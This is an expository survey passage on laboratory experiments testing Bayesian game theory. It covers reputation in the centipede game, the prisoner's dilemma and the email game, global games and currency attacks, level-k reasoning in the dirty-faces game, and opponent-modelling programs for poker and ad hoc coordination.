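In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) ran the chain-store game itself, with one monopolist facing eight competitors in turn. Ordinary monopolists commonly fought all the early entrants, whether or not the experimenters had included tough monopolists, although the textbook prediction is that nobody fights when there are no tough ones. Jung and colleagues still rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions and found important departures from more general versions of the theory. Schmidt, describing an earlier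 draft, reports that homemade priors would not explain the departures.

### Passing in the centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pile of money, which ends the game, or pass, which makes the pile grow. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had people play with a pile that started at 50 cents and doubled with each pass. In their four-move game, player 1 can take 40 cents and leave 10. If she passes, player 2 can take 80 cents and leave 20, and so on. If both players always pass, player 1 gets 6.40 dollars and player 2 gets 1.60.

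At the last move player 2 does better to take 3.20 than to pass and get 1.60. Player 1 should therefore take on the move before, player 2 on the move before that, and so on back to the first move. This is the chain-store argument again, but player 1 took at once in only 37 of 662 games.

A few altruists, who always pass because they care about the total payoff, could explain why selfish players also pass in the centipede game. Suppose a selfish player could take 4 units now. If she passes and her opponent takes, she gets 2. If he passes too, she can take 16 on her next move. Passing is at least as good as taking when the chance q that he passes satisfies 16q + 2(1 − q) ≥ 4, that is, when q ≥ 1/7.

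If 5 per cent of players are altruists, q is too low when only altruists pass. But a selfish player 2 can pass at the second move about 32 per cent of the time, and so raise player 1's belief that he is an altruist from 5 per cent to exactly 1/7. Together with the altruists, that means 35 per cent of second players pass, so player 1 should always pass at the first move. At the third move, a selfish player 1 passes about 10 per cent of the time, which makes the total 1/7 again. The equilibrium compares with the 281 four-move games at the basic stakes as follows:

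| Game ends | Equilibrium with 5% altruists | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| First move | 0% | 7% |
| Second move | 65% | 36% |
| Third move | 30% | 37% |
| Fourth move | 4% | 15% |
| Nobody takes | 1% | 5% |

Assuming a tiny share of altruists therefore brings the prediction much closer to the data, though people still kept passing for longer than predicted. McKelvey and Palfrey's full model adds errors and lets people hold different beliefs about how common altruists are. Its estimate of the share of altruists is about 5 per cent, and Schmidt notes that the beliefs the model requires are biased in much the same way as a homemade prior.

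The estimate also has to fit different groups of people. Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science (1994), reported that Caltech students took the money so early that they produced very little data on the late rounds, unlike students from a nearby college.

*An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, by Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey, keeps the total payoff fixed, so passing changes only how the players divide it. Someone who cares about the total therefore has no reason to pass, and the equilibrium outcome is also the fair one. Players still frequently failed to reach that outcome, so altruism can't be the only reason people pass. Error is an obvious candidate for another reason, since a player who expects others to make errors has some reason to pass herself.

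### Cooperation that ends near the end

The prisoner's dilemma played a known number of times has the same structure. Suppose each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 12 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is always better in the last round and so, by backward induction, in every round. Healy (2005) summarises a 1982 paper by David Kreps, Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson as showing that a small probability of unconditionally cooperative players can lead selfish ones to cooperate fully in the early rounds.

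A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much doubt this takes. Suppose an opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, with probability q, and otherwise always defects. A player can always defect herself, or play tit-for-tat and defect only in the last of m rounds. Against tit-for-tat, the cooperative plan earns 3 more in each of the m − 1 earlier rounds. Against a constant defector it loses 4, once. It is better when

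q ≥ 4 / (3(m − 1) + 4)

The threshold is 57 per cent with two rounds and 13 per cent with ten. It falls further if selfish opponents also imitate tit-for-tat, as they do in the full equilibrium.

James Andreoni and John Miller tested the theory in 1993 with these payoffs and ten rounds. People who kept the same partner for all ten rounds cooperated more than people who changed partners every round, and they cooperated more in early rounds than in late ones. In another group, everyone knew they had an even chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, and this group cooperated even more.

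Average behaviour fits reputation-building, but individual behaviour fits it less well. In a similar experiment that Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross published in 1996, only about a quarter of the participants played consistently with the theory, and cooperation was more common than it predicts. People also cooperated in single games, not just repeated ones. Altruism can explain this, but reputation can't, because no reputation is at stake in a single game.

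Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018) reviewed earlier experiments and ran a new one. They found that people settle on a plan to cooperate up to some round, as long as the other player does, and to defect afterwards. With experience, people start defecting earlier, but the change is slow enough that plenty of cooperation can remain when an experiment ends. How much people cooperated at the start depended on something close to the threshold calculated above, which is how likely a cooperative opponent must be before cooperating is worthwhile.

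This slow decline is hard to explain with a single prior. If a fixed share of cooperative types supported cooperation, and people knew that share, the first defection should settle at some round. People would defect earlier and earlier if they began by overestimating the share and then corrected their estimate, or if they learned to defect one round before their last partner did.

### A fitted prior and a measured belief

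A homemade prior might be a real belief that people bring with them, or a number that makes up for errors in the theory. The theory is little help in deciding which, because it fits too many outcomes. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved that, in a long enough repeated game, a suitably chosen type with a tiny probability can support almost any outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself. A researcher who can pick the hidden type after seeing the data can therefore explain nearly anything. Economists had the same worry about models that let players' priors differ.

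Researchers can test a reputation model much more strictly if they estimate the types from separate data, instead of choosing the share of types that best fits the behaviour they want to explain. For instance, they can estimate how altruistic or spiteful people are from bargaining games and the last move of the centipede game, where reputation no longer matters, and then predict the earlier moves. This has worked reasonably well for the centipede game and for some games in which people contribute to a shared fund.

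Schmidt used the lending data to test whether some ordinary borrowers really do act honestly, as bankers may believe. A model in which the actual share of such borrowers equals the share bankers expect fitted 11 of 15 sessions acceptably, but he could reject it for three of the five designs as a whole. When he let the two shares differ in Camerer and Weigelt's sessions with a 33 per cent chance of honest borrowers, his best estimate was that 32 per cent of ordinary borrowers acted honestly while bankers expected only 7 per cent to.

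He also checked whether extra parameters alone produced the good fits. A model in which everybody randomises at fixed rates, regardless of earlier play, did much worse than the reputation models with a homemade prior, although it had more free parameters than any of them. So people do respond to a borrower's record roughly as the theory describes. Schmidt called the adjusted theory "descriptive" rather than "predictive", because the right adjustment depended on who took part. That seems right for the lending experiments. The prior locates the start of default in data already collected, but it would have misled anybody who used it to forecast Ochs and Neral's second treatment.

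Asking people what they believe avoids some of this guesswork. Masaki Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) had participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, some with a known last round and some without, and asked them during play how likely the other person was to cooperate. Participants' answers were fairly accurate on average. In games with a known end, they expected cooperation to fall as the end approached, even if it had not yet fallen. Players who merely extrapolated from past rounds would not expect this. But participants overestimated cooperation in the late rounds, which is the direction of error that a homemade prior requires.

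Aoyagi and colleagues then worked out from these answers which complete strategies each person expected others to use. Most people chose a strategy that made sense given their own expectations, so the assumption that people best-reply held up better here than in the auctions where people bid against copies of themselves. People overestimated how many others played as they did and underestimated how many played less cooperatively. Cooperative and selfish participants therefore disagreed about how common cooperative people were, and a single homemade prior for all participants would misdescribe both.

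## Coordinating when others may know something different

A depositor who thinks her bank is sound may still withdraw her money if she expects other depositors to withdraw theirs. Their choices depend on their beliefs about the bank and about what she will do. When players want to match each other's actions like this, the higher levels of Harsanyi's regress, which the auctions and urn games hardly tested, can decide the outcome.

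### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein constructed an extreme case, which Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, called paradoxical. Two players, Ann and Bob, each choose A or B. A is the better joint choice in state a, and B in state b. With illustrative payoffs in dollars, and the probabilities that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses, the game is:

| State a (probability 0.51) | Bob: A | Bob: B |
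|---|---|---|
| Ann: A | 10, 10 | 0, −20 |
| Ann: B | −20, 0 | 0, 0 |

| State b (probability 0.49) | Bob: A | Bob: B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: A | 0, 0 | 0, −20 |
| Ann: B | −20, 0 | 10, 10 |

Anyone who chooses B alone loses 20. Only Ann learns the state. If it is b, her computer automatically sends Bob a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does, so the computers send 100 messages on average. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent, and chooses.

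If the state were common knowledge, they could match it every time and earn 10 each. With the messages they never manage to play B in state b:

1. In state a, Ann's computer sends nothing. A is at least as good for her as B whatever Bob does, so assume that she plays A.
2. Suppose Bob's computer has sent nothing. Either the state is a, or it is b and Ann's first message went astray. The odds on a are 0.51 to 0.0049, more than 100 to 1, and Ann plays A there. Bob should play A.
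3. Suppose Ann's computer has sent one message. She knows that the state is b. Either her message went astray, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and Bob's reply went astray, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that Bob received nothing, and so plays A, is 0.01/0.0199, or 50.25 per cent. Even if Bob would play B in the other case, choosing B earns her 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20, a loss of about 5.08. Choosing A costs nothing, so she plays A.
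4. Suppose Bob's computer has sent one message. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that this message went astray, in which case Ann is in the position of step 3 and plays A. He plays A too.
5. The same argument applies to two messages, then three, and so on without end.

Both players therefore earn 5.10 on average, the same as if they always chose A without any messages. After 50 messages Ann knows the state, knows that Bob knows it, and so on for dozens of levels. Her beliefs differ from common knowledge only at levels beyond these, but that difference reverses her choice.

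This result depends on the confirmations forming a chain, but not much on the other details of the exchange. *Faulty Communication* shows that it survives more realistic message timing and the addition of players who meet publicly in separate groups. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, by contrast, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate on the risky action if messages rarely fail. Suppose the mediator sends each player one message in state b, and each message fails independently 1 per cent of the time. A player who receives hers thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the other has received his. If both play B on receiving a message, her expected payoff from B is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.70. B remains the better choice until a third of messages fail. These players have far fewer levels of shared knowledge than Ann and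 Bob after 50 messages, but each is confident about what the other will do.

### Investing on a noisy signal

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, found a similar effect in a much larger class of games. In a global game, chance selects the payoffs and each player observes them with a little noise. In a simple example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, two players each decide whether to invest. Investing pays t if the other invests and t − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0.

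If t is public and lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria in which neither player randomises. At t = 0.4, for example, both earn 0.4 if both invest, but someone who invests alone loses 0.6, so both staying out is also an equilibrium. The theory doesn't predict which will happen.

Now let t be equally likely to take any value in a wide range, and let each player see a private signal x that is equally likely to be anywhere within 0.1 of t. Her best estimate of t is x. If she thinks the other will invest with probability q, she expects to earn

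x − (1 − q)

from investing. Suppose that both players invest when their signals exceed some cutoff k. A player whose signal is exactly k thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below hers, so q is 1/2. She must be indifferent at the cutoff, which means that k − 1/2 = 0. The cutoff is 1/2.

This is also the only rule that survives repeated deletion of bad choices. Someone with a signal below 0 should stay out even if she is sure the other will invest. A player who understands this, and whose signal is only just above 0, thinks it almost an even chance that the other's signal is below 0 and that he will stay out. She should therefore stay out as well. More exactly, if her signal is d above some value, with d at most 0.2, the chance that the other's signal is below that value is (0.2 − d)²/0.08. She should stay out for any x smaller than this chance, which gives a new limit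 of 0.11. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, above which everyone should invest:

| Steps of reasoning | Stay out below | Invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The limits meet at 1/2 only after infinitely many steps, and they approach it more slowly when there is less noise. If signals are within 0.01 of t, each step moves a limit by less than 0.02, so it takes more than 20 steps to get from 0 to 0.4.

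Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, vanishing noise leads to what Harsanyi and Selten called the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action is best against an opponent equally likely to choose either action. In state b of the electronic mail game, that action is A, because playing B against such an opponent loses 5 on average. Pauzner, David Frankel and Stephen Morris extended the uniqueness result to games with any number of players and actions, but in those games the surviving equilibrium can depend on the shape of the noise distribution.

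### Attacking a currency in the laboratory

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied Bayesian games to currency crises in 1998. Speculators profit from selling a currency only if enough others sell too. When they all know the state of the economy, there can be two equilibria, one with an attack and one without, so an attack may be unpredictable. When each speculator has private information about the economy instead, there is only one equilibrium. Some economists concluded that central banks could cause instability by publishing information.

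Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared coordination under public and private information. An earlier version, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, gives the design in detail. In each of 25 sessions, 15 students in Frankfurt or Barcelona chose between a safe payoff T of 20 or 50 and a risky option that paid Y if enough of them chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was random between 10 and 90, and the number of people needed fell as Y rose. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each student saw only a private signal within 10 of Y. Each student made 160 choices and learned the results after every ten.

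About 92 per cent of the inexperienced students' sets of ten choices were consistent with a cutoff, above which they took the risk. The table shows the average cutoffs over the last four rounds. The "efficient" rule is to take the risk whenever everybody would gain if all did so, and the global-game prediction for public information is the limit as noise vanishes:

| T | People needed at Y = 40 | Efficient rule | Public: predicted | Public: observed | Private: predicted | Private: observed |
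|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 20 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 32.4 | 29.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 44.0 | 37.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 |
| 50 | 6 | 50 | 60.0 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 55.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 64.0 | 52.6 | 66.0 | 57.0 |

The private-information prediction is very accurate in the second row and 9 points too high in the last. The public-information cutoffs are 6 to 11 points below the global-game solution, towards the efficient rule. Changes in the safe payoff and in the number of people needed both moved behaviour in the predicted direction, apart from a negligible reversal with public information and T = 50. The rows for six people are based on only two sessions per condition.

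Attacks were at least as predictable with public information as with private information. In 24 of 26 stages with public information, a single value of Y separated all the failed attacks from all the successful ones, compared with 9 of 24 stages with private information. Cutoffs varied between groups by about the same amount in both conditions. Public information made attacks slightly more common, because it lowered the value at which they began to succeed by about 2.5 points.

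That small difference contradicts the theory, which predicts more attacks when private signals are noisier. Public information is the limiting case with no noise, so it should have produced the fewest attacks. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure about Y as well as about each other prefer to wait for a state in which fewer allies are needed. They also found that the public cutoffs fit a much simpler account, in which each student assumes that every other student takes the risk with probability 2/3 and chooses the best reply to that. With ten people needed at Y = 40, this gives cutoffs of 40 and 52. They chose 2/3 after seeing the data, so they say the comparison is not a fair test.

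Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, also compared noisy signals about payoffs with common information. According to Heinemann and colleagues, who describe an earlier version, behaviour did not differ significantly between the two conditions and converged in both to the equilibrium of the private-information game. This is only limited support for the theory, because the predicted action in that game was also risk-dominant and the safest, so a merely cautious player would have chosen it. There were also only five possible states, which may have been too few to reveal a small effect of information.

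### More precise signals, more optimism

Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, varied the precision of the signals by setting the standard deviation of the noise to 0, 1, 10 or 20 in different groups. Two players each chose between a safe action that paid 0 and a risky one that cost T and returned θ if it succeeded. For intermediate values of θ, the risky action succeeded only if both players chose it.

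As the noise vanishes, the equilibrium cutoff approaches 2T. A player whose signal equals the cutoff thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below it, so her expected payoff from taking the risk is θ/2 − T, which is zero at θ = 2T. The efficient rule is to take the risk once θ is above T, as long as success is possible there. Most people used cutoffs, but the cutoffs responded to precision in the opposite direction from the theory, moving towards the efficient rule instead of 2T when signals were very precise.

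To find out why, Szkup and Trevino asked people for their beliefs. On average people judged θ accurately, especially when signals were fairly precise, but they misjudged the other player. They were too optimistic that she would take the risk when signals were precise, and too pessimistic when signals were noisy. People who feel sure about the state also seem to feel sure about each other. In the theory, by contrast, a player near the cutoff becomes less sure of the other's action as signals become more precise, since even a tiny difference between their signals can put them on opposite sides of the cutoff.

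### How many steps people take

The dirty-faces game measures how far people reason about each other more directly than the currency experiment or Szkup and Trevino's does. Two players each have a red or a white face and see only the other's. An announcement tells them that at least one face is red. In each period, each player either waits or claims to be red, and the game ends once somebody claims. A false claim loses more money than a correct one earns.

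A player who sees a white face knows that her own is red, which takes one step of reasoning. A player who sees a red face should wait. If the other player also waits, he must have seen a red face, since otherwise he would have claimed that his own was red. She should then claim in the second period, which takes two steps. Roberto Weber ran the first experiment in 2001 with students at Caltech, which selects them partly for their skill at such puzzles, and half of them failed to take the second step.

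*Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) introduced a model of limited reasoning for games played in stages, and *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2025) applied it to this game. Level-0 players choose at random. A level-k player thinks that everyone else is at some level from 0 to k − 1, and she has the true relative proportions of those levels. (In the model of level-k bidders, a player instead thinks everyone else is exactly one level below her.) As the game goes on, she uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about both the other player's level and his type.

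A level-1 player thinks that the other chooses at random, so she learns nothing from his waiting, and after seeing a red face she waits for ever. Lin estimated an average level of 1.27 from an earlier experiment by Ralph Bayer and Mickey Chan with 42 people. That puts about 28 per cent of people at level 0, 36 per cent at level 1 and 23 per cent at level 2. A level-2 player therefore thinks the other is at level 0 with probability 0.44 and at level 1 with probability 0.56. Suppose she sees a red face, starts with a 2/3 chance that her own is red, and then sees the other wait. If her face is white, he must be a level-0 player who happened to wait, which has probability 1/3 × 0.44 × 1/2 = 0.07. If her face is red, he waits with certainty at level 1 and half the time at level 0, which gives 2/3 × (0.56 + 0.22) = 0.52. She is now about 88 per cent sure that her face is red, whereas in equilibrium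 she would be certain. Whether she claims depends on the size of the penalty.

Unlike equilibrium theory, the model also implies that people should play differently if they must choose a complete plan in advance. With five periods, a random player picks one of six plans, so he waits in the first period five times in six instead of half the time. His waiting is then weaker evidence, and the level-2 player would be only 83 per cent sure.

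Lin tested this with 118 students at the University of California, Irvine. Over 80 per cent of those who saw a white face claimed at once under either procedure. Among those who saw a red face and reached the second period, 60 per cent of those playing period by period claimed, but only 22 per cent of those who chose plans did. Equilibrium predicts 100 per cent in both cases. More than a third of the plans made after seeing a red face were never to claim.

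The model predicted the direction of this difference better than its size. Lin had used the estimate from the earlier data to predict the gap for six combinations of payoffs. In one, the predicted and observed gaps were both 31 percentage points. In four others, the model predicted gaps of 3 to 7 points, but the observed gaps were 30 to 43. In the last, it predicted that people with plans would claim more often by 19 points, but they claimed less often by 43.

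A simpler reason for the gap may be that people who choose a plan in advance have to imagine the other player waiting, while people who play period by period see it happen. Seeing events also helped the voters in Esponda and Vespa's experiment. When Lin fitted a version of cursed equilibrium with random errors, the estimated cursedness was 1.00 for people choosing plans and 0.10 for people playing period by period. Cohen and Li's sequential model would suggest this pattern, but Lin did not fit that model. The cognitive hierarchy model with errors fitted better than the cursed one under both procedures.

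The estimated number of steps is not very stable either. For people playing period by period, it averages 1.31 if the model lets higher-level players make random errors and 0.28 if it doesn't. For people choosing plans, it is 0.39 in both versions. The model attributes failures to low expectations of others, but Lin cites two experiments in which people still failed when they played against fully rational robots. Some of them evidently cannot do the reasoning themselves, like the bidders who kept overbidding against copies of their own bids.

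### What is left of the regress

Each type in the universal belief space is an infinite list of beliefs, including beliefs about other players' beliefs, and the electronic mail game and the global game show that the higher levels of this list can matter as much as the first few. Heinemann and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did not reason beyond three levels, and many people in the dirty-faces games did not reach the second. If people stop reasoning at these levels, their behaviour cannot depend on the higher ones.

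In the investment game with noise of 0.1, three steps of reasoning settle what to do only for signals below 0.19 or above 0.81. People in the laboratory chose cutoffs between these values, often close to the global-game prediction. They could have done so by a shortcut, because a player who thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out arrives at the cutoff of 1/2 in a single step. A cutoff close to the prediction is therefore poor evidence that people reason through the hierarchy. Changing the precision of information is a better test, because it changes the higher levels of the hierarchy but barely affects the shortcut. In both experiments that found an effect of precision, the effect went against the theory.

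Such models are also difficult to apply outside the laboratory. Suppose a researcher interviews Ann after 50 messages and asks what she believes, what she thinks Bob believes, and so on for three levels. Her answers would be the same as if the state were common knowledge, but the theory says that she should play A after 50 messages and may play B under common knowledge. The researcher therefore cannot tell from her answers which action the theory predicts, just as such questions could not rule out a common prior in Lipman's examples.

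A type with one or two levels of belief is probably enough to model most people, and stopping there avoids predictions that depend on the fiftieth message. The researcher must then specify the level at which each person stops, and the results from Lin's two procedures suggest that this level changes with how the same game is presented.

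## Programs that infer an opponent's type

When people fail in a game like dirty faces, they may have updated their beliefs badly, expected too little of each other or lost track of the reasoning. A programmer knows exactly how a program updates its beliefs and chooses a reply, so if it does badly, the most likely cause is what the programmer assumed about the other players. Researchers have written such programs mainly for poker and for tasks in which an agent works with unfamiliar partners.

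### Three-card poker

In 1950 Harold Kuhn published a poker game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 can bet another chip or check, which means passing without betting. If she bets, player 2 either calls by matching the bet or folds and gives up the pot. If she checks, he can check or bet, and if he bets, she must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

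This game of imperfect information has the form that Harsanyi's construction produces. The deal is the opening lottery, and a player's card is her type. The deck gives both players the same prior, in which each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6.

In equilibrium, player 1 picks a number a between 0 and 1/3. She bets a jack with probability a, as a bluff, and a king with probability 3a. She never bets a queen. Suppose player 2 holds the queen and sees a bet. Before the bet, the jack and the king were equally likely, so the probability of a bluff is now

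½a / (½a + ½ × 3a) = 1/4

A call costs one chip and wins the three in the pot if player 1 has the jack. Compared with folding, it gains ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0 on average, so player 2 is indifferent. He calls one time in three, which makes player 1 indifferent between bluffing and checking with a jack. If she bluffs, she loses two chips to a king. Against a queen, she loses two chips a third of the time and wins one otherwise, which averages zero. Her average loss from bluffing is therefore one chip, the same as from checking.

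Player 2 knows from the deck only that the jack and the king are equally likely. To work out how likely a bet is to be a bluff, he also needs to know player 1's strategy. If she bets jacks as often as kings, half her bets are bluffs, and calling gains one chip on average over folding. An equilibrium player still calls only a third of the time, so he gives up an average of two thirds of a chip each time he faces such a bet. A program can win those chips only by learning how its opponent plays. The opponent's strategy is then a second hidden fact about her, and Bayes' rule applies to it as it does to her card.

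### Learning how an opponent plays

*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first appeared in 2005) applied this idea to larger poker games. The program starts with a prior over complete strategies. After each hand, it multiplies the probability of each strategy by the chance that it would have produced the opponent's actions. If a player folds, the opponent's cards stay hidden, so the program adds up the chances over all the cards the opponent could have held.

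Suppose a program playing Kuhn's game holds the queen and considers two types of opponent equally likely. The cautious type bets only with a king, and the bluffer bets with either a jack or a king. The opponent is equally likely to hold either card, so the cautious type bets half the time and the bluffer always bets. After a bet, the odds are therefore 2 to 1 that the opponent is the bluffer, even if the program folds and never sees the card. If the program calls and sees a king, the odds return to even, because both types always bet with a king. If it sees a jack, the opponent must be the bluffer.

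Southey and colleagues compared three ways to use the posterior. The program can choose the best reply to the whole mixture of strategies, to the single most probable strategy, or to one strategy that it draws at random from the posterior. They tested all three in Leduc hold'em, a game they devised with six cards and two rounds of betting. In each match of 200 hands, the program considered 1,000 strategies drawn from its prior.

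Against opponents drawn from the same prior, all three versions clearly outperformed a program that modelled opponents from the frequencies of their past actions. Southey and colleagues point out that this was the easiest possible test, because the prior was correct. The three versions also played against an exact equilibrium strategy, which no player can beat on average. The prior described this opponent poorly, yet within 20 hands the posterior had settled almost entirely on one of the 1,000 strategies. This showed only that the chosen strategy fitted the hands better than the other 999.

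A run of bad luck could lead the frequency-based program to predict that the opponent would always show a winning hand. It then folded, so it never saw the cards that would have corrected the prediction. A prior that assigns some probability to bluffing guards against this.

Texas hold'em has about 10^18 possible situations, and a player almost never meets the same one twice, so the program can learn only if its prior links different situations. Southey and colleagues used a prior written by an expert, with ten numbers for features such as how often the opponent bluffs compared with the equilibrium rate. Over 200 hands, their program did about as well as the frequency-based one. Their program assumed that the opponent never changes her strategy, which is unrealistic for a person who can learn.

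### Programs that play the equilibrium

Later poker programs succeeded mostly by ignoring who the opponent was. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often can't lose on average, whatever her opponent does. The standard way to find such a strategy is counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays against itself many times. For each decision, it keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned than its current strategy did. It then favours the actions with the highest totals, and the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium.

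Ju, Fang and Luo (2024) write in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* that CFR+, a faster version of CFR, made it possible to beat professional players. Researchers at the University of Alberta used it in 2015 to nearly solve two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. In 2017 the programs Libratus and DeepStack beat professionals at the two-player game with unlimited bets, and in 2019 Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player version.

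Some programs also track public beliefs, the probabilities that an observer who sees the actions but no private cards would assign to each hidden card. After player 1 bets in Kuhn's game, this observer thinks player 1 has a jack with probability 1/4 and a king with probability 3/4. Each player can then combine the public belief with her own card. An early program of this kind, the Bayesian Action Decoder, played the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players signal what they know through their moves. In 2020 Facebook's program ReBeL used public beliefs to reach a superhuman level in two-player hold'em.

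Ju and colleagues added beliefs to an older learning method to handle opponents who make mistakes. A Nash equilibrium strategy can be poor in positions that good players never reach, but perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires a best reply there too. In a version of Leduc hold'em, their program earned about 49 per cent more than standard regret minimisation when opponents made errors.

Programs now beat people at two-player poker, and researchers use the computed equilibrium as a standard for judging play. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) calculate equilibria for Leduc hold'em and four other games so precisely that an ideal opponent could gain at most 0.013 per cent of the largest payoff. They then score language models against these equilibria at every decision. The success of poker programs shows that equilibrium is good advice in such games, but not that it describes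 how people play, since the programs win money because people depart from it.

### Partners who have never met

Equilibrium is much less useful when players have to cooperate. If two people want to meet, going to the Bach concert together is one equilibrium and going to the Stravinsky concert together is another, but they gain nothing if each goes to a different concert. A robot that joins an unfamiliar team constantly faces this problem. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) used Harsanyi's types to address it in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, first published in 2013. They define a type as a complete rule of behaviour that gives the probability of each possible action, based on everything that has happened so far. A type can be a fixed habit or a method of learning.

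They call the algorithm Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, after Harsanyi and Richard Bellman, who developed the standard method for valuing an action by everything that can follow from it:

1. The designer supplies a set of types that a partner might have, with a prior probability for each.
2. After each move, the program multiplies the probability of every type by the chance which that type gave to the partner's action, and rescales the results to add up to 1.
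3. For each of its own actions, the program calculates the expected total payoff, averaged over the types. The calculation allows for how its beliefs would change after each possible reply.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected payoff, and returns to step 2.

The program uses Harsanyi's types and Bayes' rule but not his equilibrium concept. It needs no common prior and does not assume that the partner is rational or has beliefs about the program.

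Suppose that a partner chooses A or B in each round, and that the program considers two types equally likely. One always chooses A, and the other tosses a coin. The program earns 1 if it matches the partner's choice, or 0.8 for certain by working alone, and sees the partner's choice either way. Before the first round, the chance of A is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the program works alone. If the partner then keeps choosing A, the beliefs change as follows:

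| Choices of A seen | Probability of "always A" | Chance of A next | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Work alone |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | Choose A |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Choose A |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | Choose A |

A single B would permanently reduce the probability of "always A" to zero. That is correct if the partner has one fixed type, but if she switches between "always A" and "always B", the program eventually rules out both and has no types left. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore also used a rule that adds the probabilities each type gave to her past moves instead of multiplying them, and can give recent moves more weight. In this example, the adding rule learns how often she is of each type. But *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) shows that it fails on the simpler problem in the table. However often the partner chooses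 A, "always A" scores 1 per round and the coin-tosser 0.5, so the probability of "always A" stays at two thirds.

Even when the partner's type is fixed, the program may predict her perfectly without ever identifying her type. Albrecht and colleagues describe two types that cooperate as long as the program does. After the program defects, one switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the program starts with even odds on the two types and the partner switches after its first defection, the odds on the second type become 5 to 1 and stay there, because both types then always defect.

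### Foragers and museum visitors

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested the algorithm in a simulated foraging task, in which players with different abilities move around a grid and collect food. The heavier items need several players at once. In the hardest version, the program had two partners, and each had a one in five chance of being "defective" and changing its behaviour at random. The program considered four simple types, such as one that always walks to the nearest food. None matched the real partners exactly, because those partners saw only part of the grid or were learning.

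The program still finished 83 per cent of the tasks, compared with 73 to 75 per cent for three standard learning algorithms. In finished tasks, it earned more than twice as much per step as they did with ordinary Bayesian updating, and more than three times as much with the adding rule. Six people who played the same 1,000 tasks finished them all, and the best of them also earned more per step than a version of the program that always knew its partners' types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy think the people planned further ahead. The learning partners also coordinated poorly with the other players. They had come to behave much like the simple types that ignore everybody else, and the program often mistook them for those types.

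They also tried the program on people at a Royal Society exhibition in London in 2012, where 427 visitors, aged 9 to 72, played 20 rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or rock-paper-scissors. The designers gave the program a short list of simple behaviours and assumed that each visitor would switch between them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program earned as much as a standard learning algorithm, and the combined payoff of program and visitor was significantly higher. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy say that the program led visitors into mutual cooperation. In rock-paper-scissors, it won significantly more often than the visitors or the learning algorithm. A few crude types were therefore good enough to predict people over 20 rounds, although this doesn't show that the visitors followed them.

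### Why the prior matters after the program has learned the truth

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether the choice of prior makes much difference in a long game, given that evidence soon outweighs it. They used all 78 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. They gave the program ten possible types for its opponent, one of them correct, and tried ten ways of setting the prior. The program often identified the right type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20.

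Nevertheless, the prior often significantly affected payoffs much later, in matches of up to 10,000 rounds. Different priors led to different opening moves, and because the opponents adapted to what they saw, the game then followed a different path. A program that planned far enough ahead could detect a bad path and steer away from it. Planning only moderately further ahead sometimes made the prior matter more, because the program then detected differences between the types that it would otherwise have missed, and opened differently.

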